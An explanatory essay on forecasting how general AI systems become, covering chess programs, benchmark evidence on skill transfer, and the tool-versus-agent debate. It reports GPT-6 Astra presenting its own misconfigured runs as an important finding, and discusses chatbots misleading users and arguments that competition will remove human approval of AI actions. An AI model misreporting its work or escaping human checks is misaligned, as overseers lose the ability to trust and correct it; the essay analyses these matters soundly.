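Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the opposite mistake about timing. In a November 1957 lecture, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*), but it took almost forty. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reports that they also expected machines, within a "visible future", to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

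They thought the two achievements were connected. In 1958 they wrote with a colleague that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Anicker (2025) quotes this in *When machines take over*, a study of how computers changed professional chess, and adds that many AI researchers expected a program good enough for chess to be capable of all kinds of other tasks.

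This inference was natural, because every strong chess player they knew of was a person who could also hold a conversation and learn a trade. But all those players had the same kind of brain, so their example could not show that a general mind was the only way to play good chess.

McCarthy had a more modest hope, that chess would let researchers test ideas about thinking, and do so quickly and cheaply. He took up a comparison by Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet researcher who in the 1960s had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Fruit flies are useless in themselves, but a geneticist can keep a thousand in a bottle and breed a new generation every two weeks. By 1989 McCarthy was complaining that chess programmers had rarely pursued scientific aims and had made the subject more like a sport, and he called his 1997 review of a book on the Deep Blue matches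 *AI as Sport*.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the second belief most clearly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that some programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent rather than just chess players, and as temperamental as people. He imagined asking one for a game and being told, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He thought real intelligence depended on the ability to step outside the system one was working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a chessboard.

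The computer scientist Ernest Davis reread this passage after the 1996 match and wrote in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, since a program built "on the narrowest possible principles" could now beat almost anyone. The program could not answer a beginner's question, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak.

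Davis expected that argument to hold even if Kasparov lost, and it partly does, since someone who can think abstractly can do a great deal that Deep Blue could not. But Hofstadter forecast that a program would need this ability to win at chess, and Deep Blue won the 1997 match without it.

### How Deep Blue worked

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching ahead. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining about 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion. Chess programs reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found that one move keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins the opponent a knight. It can reject the second move without examining any other replies, because that move is already worse than the first. In the best case this leaves only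 about 2 × 35³ positions, or 86,000, which lets a program look roughly twice as far ahead in the same time.

Even so, the search usually stops long before the game ends, so the program has to estimate who is winning. Deep Blue used an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the features of a position and gives each a weight:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

With invented weights, an extra pawn might count +1.0, an exposed king −0.4 and a well-placed rook +0.2, for a total of +0.8. Deep Blue's formula had about 8,000 features. Anicker describes how programmers and professional players wrote and tuned such formulas together. The players explained what made a position good, and the programmers turned their advice into rules.

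IBM's engineers also designed special chips that generated legal chess moves and scored the results. The 1996 machine considered more than 100 million moves a second, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Chess Master Beats Computer*. The 1997 version had 480 of these chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. A human grandmaster examines about a hundred positions in a whole turn, according to Anicker.

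Almost none of this was useful for anything else. The chips generated only chess moves, and the weights applied only to chess features such as pawns and kings. Alpha-beta pruning does work for other games, but it was decades old and needs a good evaluation function for each one. Nobody could write such a function for Go, because strong players could not put enough of what they knew into rules. The design that beat the world chess champion therefore failed at Go, even though Go, like chess, has completely known rules and a clear result. Deep Blue also could not learn, so practice would not have widened its range.

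Hofstadter reacted by lowering his opinion of chess, saying in 1996 that he used to think it required thought and now realised that it did not. Years later he was still unimpressed. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes him asking whether Deep Blue's success had taught anyone how people play. These were reasonable responses to one narrow machine. But in a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat with later machine successes at Go, translation and writing poetry, and said that his whole system of beliefs was collapsing.

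He could hold both views without contradiction. If a machine succeeds at one task, the task may have needed less intelligence than people thought. That explanation gets less convincing each time machines succeed at another very different task, especially if one system can do several of them.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. It had no handwritten evaluation function and improved by playing against itself. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. A search uses both outputs to explore promising moves and choose one.

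After each game, training adjusts the network in two ways. First, it reduces the error (z − v)², where v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). If the network predicted 0.2 in a game it went on to win, the error is 0.64, so training raises its prediction for similar positions. Second, training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred. If the network gave a move 10% and the search, after looking ahead, gave it 60%, the network will rate such moves more highly next time. Both changes improve the next search.

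The full results, which DeepMind's researchers published in Science in 2018, covered three games, including shogi, or Japanese chess:

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, lost 6 and drew 839 of 1,000 games |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

The times are slightly misleading because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips. On one chip, the nine hours of chess would have taken about five years. Still, no player had to explain anything to a programmer, and Anicker notes that programs of this type found strategies new to professional chess.

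DeepMind's method was general enough to train networks for all three games, but each trained network could play only one. AlphaZero had to start from random settings for each game, and the network that had learned chess could not play shogi, which has a different board and different pieces. By the definition of general capability used here, that network was as narrow as Deep Blue.

Making a new narrow player had once taken years of expert work, but now it took some hours of computing. A forecaster would have learned more from how people made these programs than from the finished product, which was another machine that only played chess. Yudkowsky makes this point in a written discussion with Christiano and Cotra, where he says that DeepMind was pursuing generality more than raw strength, with simpler code that did more things.

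In the same exchange, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who generally expects smooth progress, estimated how far the new method was ahead of the trend in Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and by DeepMind's ratings AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra computing power and other corrections, his best guess was that AlphaZero had arrived about ten years early. He did not think this would be typical of more important technologies, because few people had been working on Go before DeepMind invested heavily in it. Extrapolating from past programs would still have been about a decade out for Go, though it would have done well for chess.

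The method needs a game that a computer can play against itself millions of times and score without a person's help, and most work can't be practiced or scored that way.

Chess programs also have goals of a kind. Anicker searched 271 hours of professional commentary and found 17 remarks that the computer "thinks" something and 8 that it "wants" something. This is a convenient way to talk about a program that will give up its queen to win ten moves later. But such a program never tries to win by distracting its opponent or preventing anyone from switching it off, because it can consider only legal chess moves. As with the governor, this limit keeps the program safe, and an agent that can use other software does not have it.

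### Teams of people and programs

In 1998, the year after his defeat, Kasparov played the first public game in which each side was a person working with a computer (ncase, *How To Become A Centaur*). People called such teams centaurs, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creatures. The combination made sense at first because programs of the time calculated accurately but were poor at long-term planning, while strong players had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

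Between 2005 and 2008, "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs, teams of humans and programs, did better than both the best humans and the best programs. For years afterwards, people cited these results as a sign that human judgement would always add something.

Human help eventually stopped improving the play of chess programs. oliviahelens dates this to around 2013, though Kasparov was still defending human-computer teams in 2017. Anicker writes that by 2017 a person could only make a program play worse. Neither source gives a test that would establish the year, and the teams' advantage probably shrank gradually as programs got better at planning. Based on these dates, the advantage lasted roughly fifteen to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory.

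Chess is a poor precedent for lasting partnership between people and machines. In 2008 a forecaster could have cited several years of tournaments in which people with machines beat machines alone, but a forecast that this would last would have been wrong within about a decade. The partnership depended on a particular weakness in the programs, which programmers were working hard to remove. Horses lost their place in much the same way, once a machine could do the work that earlier machines had left to them.

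Professional chess has nevertheless survived. Players use programs to prepare for games and then compete without them, and large audiences still watch. Kasparov noted that a recent world championship match was between the strongest humans, not the strongest players. Professionals kept their role because the rules exclude machines and spectators want to see people compete. The same conditions may well protect performers and athletes, but an employer who only wants the best result has no reason to choose a person over a better machine.

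### Whether chess is a special case

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the partnership ended. In a passage of *AI as Normal Technology* that oliviahelens quotes, they write that in chess a person on a team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". They attribute this to human limitations, "notably speed", but think most tasks are not like chess. If they are right, Deep Blue's victory and the end of the centaurs are both poor evidence about AI in medicine or law.

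oliviahelens compares this to the way people dismissed Deep Blue's victory as brute force once it had happened. It is easy to call any task special after a machine has mastered it. But the accusation is a little unfair here, because Narayanan and Kapoor also named tasks in advance, such as political forecasting, at which they expected AI not to do much better than trained people.

Speed alone explains AlphaZero's success less well than Deep Blue's. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won. It was better at judging which positions were worth examining, the skill people had thought they contributed to a centaur team. Speed mattered mainly during training, when AlphaZero acquired this judgement by playing more games than any person could in many lifetimes.

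The blog post *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, by amistrongeryet, places chess between multiplication, where computers are far ahead of people, and tasks that depend on human judgement. A feel for patterns, which people have, helps in chess, but the game is orderly enough that trillions of exact calculations help too. This seems more accurate than describing chess as a matter of speed.

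oliviahelens offers two counterexamples outside games. One is predicting protein shapes, where accuracy had been stuck at around 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The other is proving mathematical theorems. Slow calculation was not the obstacle in either case. But as in chess, researchers can check whether an answer is right, using a laboratory or a computer. Chess therefore looks like a fair precedent for tasks with clear tests of success that are easy to run, a larger group than Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation suggests. It is a poor precedent for tasks where people disagree about what a good result would be.

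### How well language models play chess

General language models can do many more tasks than the narrow, superhuman chess programs, but they play chess much worse. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a study by Sai Kolasani and colleagues, the highest-rated model was OpenAI's o3, which reached about 758 against a chess engine set to play weakly and would have lost easily to a master.

Newer models play much better. In October 2026 Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models play 32 games each against eight engines of different strengths. They converted the results to the scale that the chess website Lichess uses for fast games:

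| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Median International Master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4.5% against the median grandmaster, but ratings from different tests are hard to compare. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a leaderboard rating of 1869 for the same model, so the improvement since o3 is real but its size is uncertain. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may be stronger.

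Dedicated engines remain far ahead of language models, with ratings of about 3600 according to *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026). The rating scales don't match exactly, but if they did, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average about one point in 3,000 games against such an engine. Language models also sometimes attempt illegal moves because they lose track of where the pieces are, a mistake no engine makes.

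QUEEN, the other program in the table, shows one way to close the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network built on AlphaZero's approach, and trained the language model to read Leela's internal representation of the board. The training began with questions much like the ones Davis said Deep Blue could not answer, such as which pieces stand on a given file. Then, in each of seven rounds, the model analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, and the researchers combined the results into a better explanation and trained the model on it. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over those rounds.

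Most of this skill depended on the specialist network. At the start of this process, the model found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles with Leela, but in only 9.7% when a written list of the pieces replaced Leela. QUEEN played more than 600 points better than GPT-5.6 Sol but explained chess ideas less accurately, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, which may have helped its own score. Playing well and understanding chess in Davis's sense are still partly separate abilities.

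Hofstadter expected that a program able to beat everyone at chess would also be able to converse and turn to other subjects, such as poetry. Chess engines can do neither, yet they beat language models, which can discuss poetry and play a decent game of chess. So a forecaster cannot infer how general a system is from its best performance, or how good it is at a particular task from the range of things it can do.

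The gap between language models and chess engines is also a poor measure of what a general system can get done. Strong chess engines are free to download, and a language model that can run other software could use one to choose its moves. It would then play at the engine's level without itself getting better at chess.

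## Whether skill in one task carries over to others

Some people suspect that all of today's AI is a collection of separate skills, like a language model that gets its chess moves from an engine. On this view, skill at translation doesn't help with tax law. Others think a model applies one ability to many tasks.

On the bundle view, a model that improves at chemistry doesn't improve at law, and each new task takes its developer about as much work as the last. If there is one underlying ability, practice at some tasks also improves others, including tasks for which nobody prepared the model. The truth could easily be somewhere in between. We can't tell which view is right from the fact that all the skills are in one neural network, because a phone is also one device, and a better camera doesn't make its battery last longer.

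### One success and what follows from it

People are good at judging each other's abilities from small samples. In an essay on why predictions about AI go wrong, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes asking a stranger for directions in a foreign city. If the stranger gives a confident, sensible answer, most of us will go on to ask how to pay for the bus. Brooks calls what we observed "performance" and the wider ability we inferred from it "competence".

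We can infer one skill from another in people because human abilities tend to occur together. The same inference failed for the AI of 2017. An image-labelling system could correctly label a photo as showing people playing Frisbee in a park, but it couldn't answer any questions, such as how far a person can throw a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old could play. Hofstadter had earlier made the same mistake when he expected a champion chess program to be able to discuss poetry.

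Today's models answer Brooks's Frisbee questions easily. His remark that each new problem needed its own code, training data and learning structure was fair for most machine learning at the time, but it doesn't describe these models. His warning about inferring competence from performance is still good, because the inference is only safe if a machine's abilities go together closely, which we should measure rather than assume. The warning seems to apply to failures as well. Brooks wouldn't ask a second question of a shop assistant who sent him to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, but a model that fails at something a child can do can still do work that few adults can.

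François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a different distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), between skill at a task and the ability to acquire skills. He argues that a developer can buy almost any amount of skill at one task by writing in enough rules or supplying enough practice. Deep Blue's engineers wrote in rules, and AlphaZero got its practice by playing itself. A high level of skill is therefore weak evidence of what a system could learn next. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns tasks it has not met before. Without most of its detail, his measure for a single task is

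difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and one averages this over many tasks. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after a hundred thousand. They have the same skill, but the first gets a far higher score.

Some researchers give learning speed less weight. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that some current AI systems already have general intelligence. A pocket calculator lacks it, they write, "despite superhuman ability at calculations". To the objection that language models need far more data than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of their chess, but Chollet would presumably want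 to know which of them could learn a new game, such as bridge, more quickly. For a forecaster, slow learning matters much more where practice is scarce than where developers can supply unlimited amounts of it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the comments: a large enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. But a table can answer only questions that someone anticipated, so the natural response is to set new tasks.

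Chollet's own tests try to do this. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, gives the player small, unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This result is hard to explain if the model is only a collection of single-purpose tools, like a shelf of calculators, because nobody can build a tool in advance for a game they have never seen.

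According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, the ARC Prize team warned that a full score isn't proof of general intelligence, and OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models that had taken the test under less favourable conditions. Chollet's formula counts everything the model absorbed in training as experience, so the model may learn a new game quickly and still be a very inefficient learner overall.

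### How to measure a common factor

Psychologists have faced a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He suggested that a single general factor partly explained this. Researchers now apply the same kind of statistics to AI, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks (standard tests) in place of school subjects.

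Here are some invented scores for four models:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The first step is to find out how far the tests agree. The mean on each test is 50. For maths and coding, take each model's two distances from 50, multiply them together, and add up the results:

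(−30 × −10) + (−10 × 10) + (10 × −30) + (30 × 30) = 800

If every model had scored the same in coding as in maths, the total would have been 2,000. The correlation is therefore 800 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The correlation is also 0.4 for each of the other two pairs of tests.

A single number per model, its average score, explains 60% of the variance in the twelve scores. The squared distances of the scores from 50 add up to 6,000. If we instead guess that each score equals its model's average, so that the guess for A is 40 on every test, the squared errors add up to 2,400, which is 60% less. Principal component analysis generalizes this procedure by finding the weighted combination of tests that explains the most variance. In this example the best weights are equal, which gives the plain average.

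The common factor that explains 60% of the differences in scores depends entirely on model D, which beat the other models at everything. Models A, B and C all average 40, so without D the average explains none of the differences between them. Each pair of tests then has a correlation of −0.5, meaning that models that were better at one test tended to be worse at another.

### What the scores of real models show

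*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that one component explains about half the variance in models' scores on real benchmarks, and that the benchmarks that count most towards it all have positive weights. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the skills were separate, one would expect a much larger drop between categories. This agreement is part of the case for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale.

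These figures are less reliable than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which is the same problem as with model D. Researchers have also disagreed about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single general factor. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the spacing on Epoch AI's index, like the spacing on the IQ scale, comes from modelling assumptions, so equal steps on the index needn't be equal steps in ability.

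Even if the common factor is real, it might not mean that skill carries over, because developers train their models for many of the same things. Similarly, newer phones have better cameras, better screens and longer-lasting batteries. A statistician who scored a few hundred phones would find a strong common factor because manufacturers work on all of these features at once.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all.

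The "Claudiness" of the title is slight evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a weaker one that went with high scores on agentic tasks and low scores on vision and advanced maths. A colleague remarked that it was simply Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had worked hard on coding agents, and that work had not also produced exceptional maths ability. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on it. Developers' reported spending on specialised training data for particular industries may be better evidence, though training on such data could also improve other skills a lot.

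There is also some evidence that skill does carry over. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. GPT-3 learned subtraction through the same kind of training. Developers did not have to train these models separately for each skill.

Newer results are consistent both with skill carrying over between tasks and with developers training each skill separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on fourteen tests ranging from coding to protein design. The new model did better on every test, but the gains were very uneven. The score rose from 61.5% to 66.1% on a test of knowledge work and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robotics. Companies also choose which tests to publish. For the next few years, a forecaster may not need to know which explanation is right, because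 models will keep getting broader under either one as long as developers keep paying for training. The difference would show up in tasks that nobody trains for, or if the money ran out.

A common factor describes differences between models, so it helps predict which model will do best on a new test, but not whether that model will do well. The models could all fail a test badly and still rank in the same order as on all the other tests.

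### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how good the work is. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, and they cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over a hundred.

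An AI agent receives the client's written brief and accompanying files and has to produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for work that falls just short.

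| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In 2025 the failures were often crude. Evaluators found poor-quality work in 45.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data graphics.

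The test set-up, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. The July figure comes from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It describes a new set-up in which a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its competitors. By November Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

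Mazeika and colleagues point out that calculators replaced human computers but could not do the new jobs those people moved into. An AI that could do all remote work, without having been trained specifically for the test, probably could do the new jobs of the workers it replaced.

No model has reached that level yet, as the best score is 41.3%. The index also leaves out physical work, teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, and its single total doesn't show how many of the 23 fields the successes came from. Still, the jump is hard to explain on a strict bundle view. The organisers keep 230 of the 240 projects private, so developers can't train on them directly, and a typical project requires reading a brief, choosing software, making several kinds of file and noticing what is wrong with them.

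### Proteins from a general model

Specialised engines still beat language models at chess, and researchers have mostly used specialised programs such as RFdiffusion to design new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. For one target, the model proposed ways the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow this fit. A laboratory tested 322 designs and found that 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

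In another experiment, the model rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 attached to their targets, as did 179 of 272 altered fragments of antibodies used as medicines. These rates are much higher, but the model started from proteins that already worked.

The original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of RFdiffusion's designs succeeded, so the specialist seems to be ahead, although the two figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and to choose which candidates to test. On a benchmark scored by computer, without laboratory work, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark.

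For protein design, OpenAI used a model that people were also using to write programs and answer questions about law, whereas a calculator maker would have to build a different machine. The experiments can't show how much of the model's skill came from other fields, since its training data may well have contained a lot about proteins. But they show that one system can come close to a specialist in a field far from its main uses, which no chess program ever did.

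### Where strong models still fail

Epoch AI also tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

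The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that needed judgement. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. One easy task, making a basic chart, was removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

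About a month later, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index. This shows the limits of a common factor in practice, since the best models overall were still not good enough at these jobs.

A strong model can also lead other models in one field and trail them in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks Epoch AI's index down by field. Astra has a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall although it was bad at software engineering.

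Weak spots can disappear quickly, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. So a list of things AI can't do is a poor basis for a forecast unless it includes dates.

How reliably an agent performs a task is separate from how many tasks it can do. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An invented example shows why a single success rate can't measure both reliability and range. Two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts across a hundred tasks. The first always succeeds at the same eighty tasks and always fails at the other twenty,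 while the second has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If an employer needs five successes in a row, the first agent can still do eighty of the tasks, but the second will manage only about 33 of the hundred (0.8⁵ is roughly 0.33). The employer also knows in advance which tasks to give the first agent.

Language models show that a machine can learn to do many things before it does them dependably. Anyone used to calculators may instead expect a machine that can do many things to be at least as dependable as a machine that does one.

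### How well the picture of a bundle fits

Current models can no longer be described as a shelf of calculators, each built for one task. The same model can work out an unfamiliar game, complete a freelance project and write a usable program. Because the projects in the Remote Labor Index are private, developers are unlikely to have prepared models for each of these successes individually. Models may still have learned some of their abilities separately, since developers have trained them on an enormous range of tasks and nobody outside the companies can say how much skill carried over from one task to another.

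Success at maths or coding won't necessarily bring equal success at everything else. Skill seems quite likely to carry over to work that resembles what developers already train for and where they can check the results. The evidence is much weaker for work that depends on judgement and leaves little data, and tests of that work are a better guide for forecasters than a model's general score.

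## Whether useful tools come to act without direction

A language model can have a wide range of skills and still do nothing until someone gives it a task. Engines and calculators had no part that could choose a series of steps, so people had to choose their tasks, and manufacturers never had to decide against building a calculator that made plans.

With later software, people more often chose whether a program would act without direction. A route-planning program could draw a map or, if someone connected it to the steering, steer a car. Other programs have for decades acted without waiting for approval. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without the driver approving each change, and high-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders. The disagreement about AI is over whether people will continue to have this choice, and make it, as systems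 become more capable.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that they could. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

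1. A program like this first calculates which action would score best.
2. It then either displays the result, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent.
3. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all software, so they can choose which kind to build.
4. A program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone.
5. A very capable AI could therefore be a tool, and it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

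He thought this should be the default picture of how general AI would work. *Tools versus agents*, a response to his proposal, describes a hypothetical AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds that it could either kill everyone or cure all diseases. A tool would list both plans, and a person would choose. The example makes checking look easy because the first plan is obviously bad.

### Yudkowsky's reply

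Yudkowsky answered later that year that displaying a result is simple for a road map but not for a difficult plan. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation for it was a search through billions of positions. An AI might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might be unable to confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, so anyone who approved the plan would be trusting the program.

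One remedy is to make the program give explanations that people understand. But the program would then choose its words for their effect on a person, and someone would have to define the right effect. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a program designed to make accurate predictions for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

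Some readers objected that this is an odd sort of tool, since Google Maps has no model of what drivers believe and a program that recommends treatments could work without one. They were right about programs that follow a simple formula, such as minimizing journey time. Chatbots are closer to what Yudkowsky feared. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers people like, even wrong ones. A chatbot can therefore mislead its user without being an agent, so Karnofsky's fourth step is too optimistic.

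Yudkowsky also denied that software usually just gives advice. People notice the programs they interact with, but computers rearrange their memory without anyone's permission, and factories don't fit workers with bracelets that signal how to move their arms. He thought programmers mostly involve a person when the software can't yet do the whole job. This is a good correction to Karnofsky, but all of Yudkowsky's examples are machines with narrow abilities. People accept unsupervised machines that can do very little, such as the governor, but they might be more careful with one that can do almost anything.

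### Gwern on why tools become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects competition to overcome that caution. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that agents will be worth more to their users than tools and will also learn better. Despite the title, the argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything.

The economic half relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a machine spends nine minutes on each step of a job, and a person spends one minute approving it. If engineers make the machine a hundred times faster, a step takes 1.09 minutes instead of ten, and no further improvement to the machine can bring it below one minute. Removing the person at the start would have saved only a tenth of the time, but removing them now would make the job twelve times faster. The user therefore gains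 more by not checking as the machine improves.

Gwern adds that people who rarely intervene lose the skill to do it well, and that customers want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a way to reach the destination. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move toward tools that act without direction, but Gwern expects the pressure for it to continue.

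This assumes that approval is worth less than the time it takes, which is true of trades that last microseconds but often false elsewhere. A bank may readily accept a minute's delay to check a large transfer. People can also check work less often. In the example, a job of a hundred steps takes 109 minutes if someone approves each step, but ten minutes if someone spends one minute inspecting the finished work. Competition should therefore eliminate step-by-step approval well before it eliminates inspection of the result, although a final inspection can't prevent harm done along the way.

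The other half of Gwern's argument is about learning. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. Statisticians know the advantage from trials that they adjust as results come in, which can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial needs. Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool does, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. (The agent has to learn when acting doesn't help, as Gwern notes.)

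The proof compares only performance, while Karnofsky preferred tools because they were safer. Gwern also stretches the word "action" to cover things like a network giving more weight to one part of its input. Every chatbot does that for each word it writes, yet it still stops after its reply until the user writes again.

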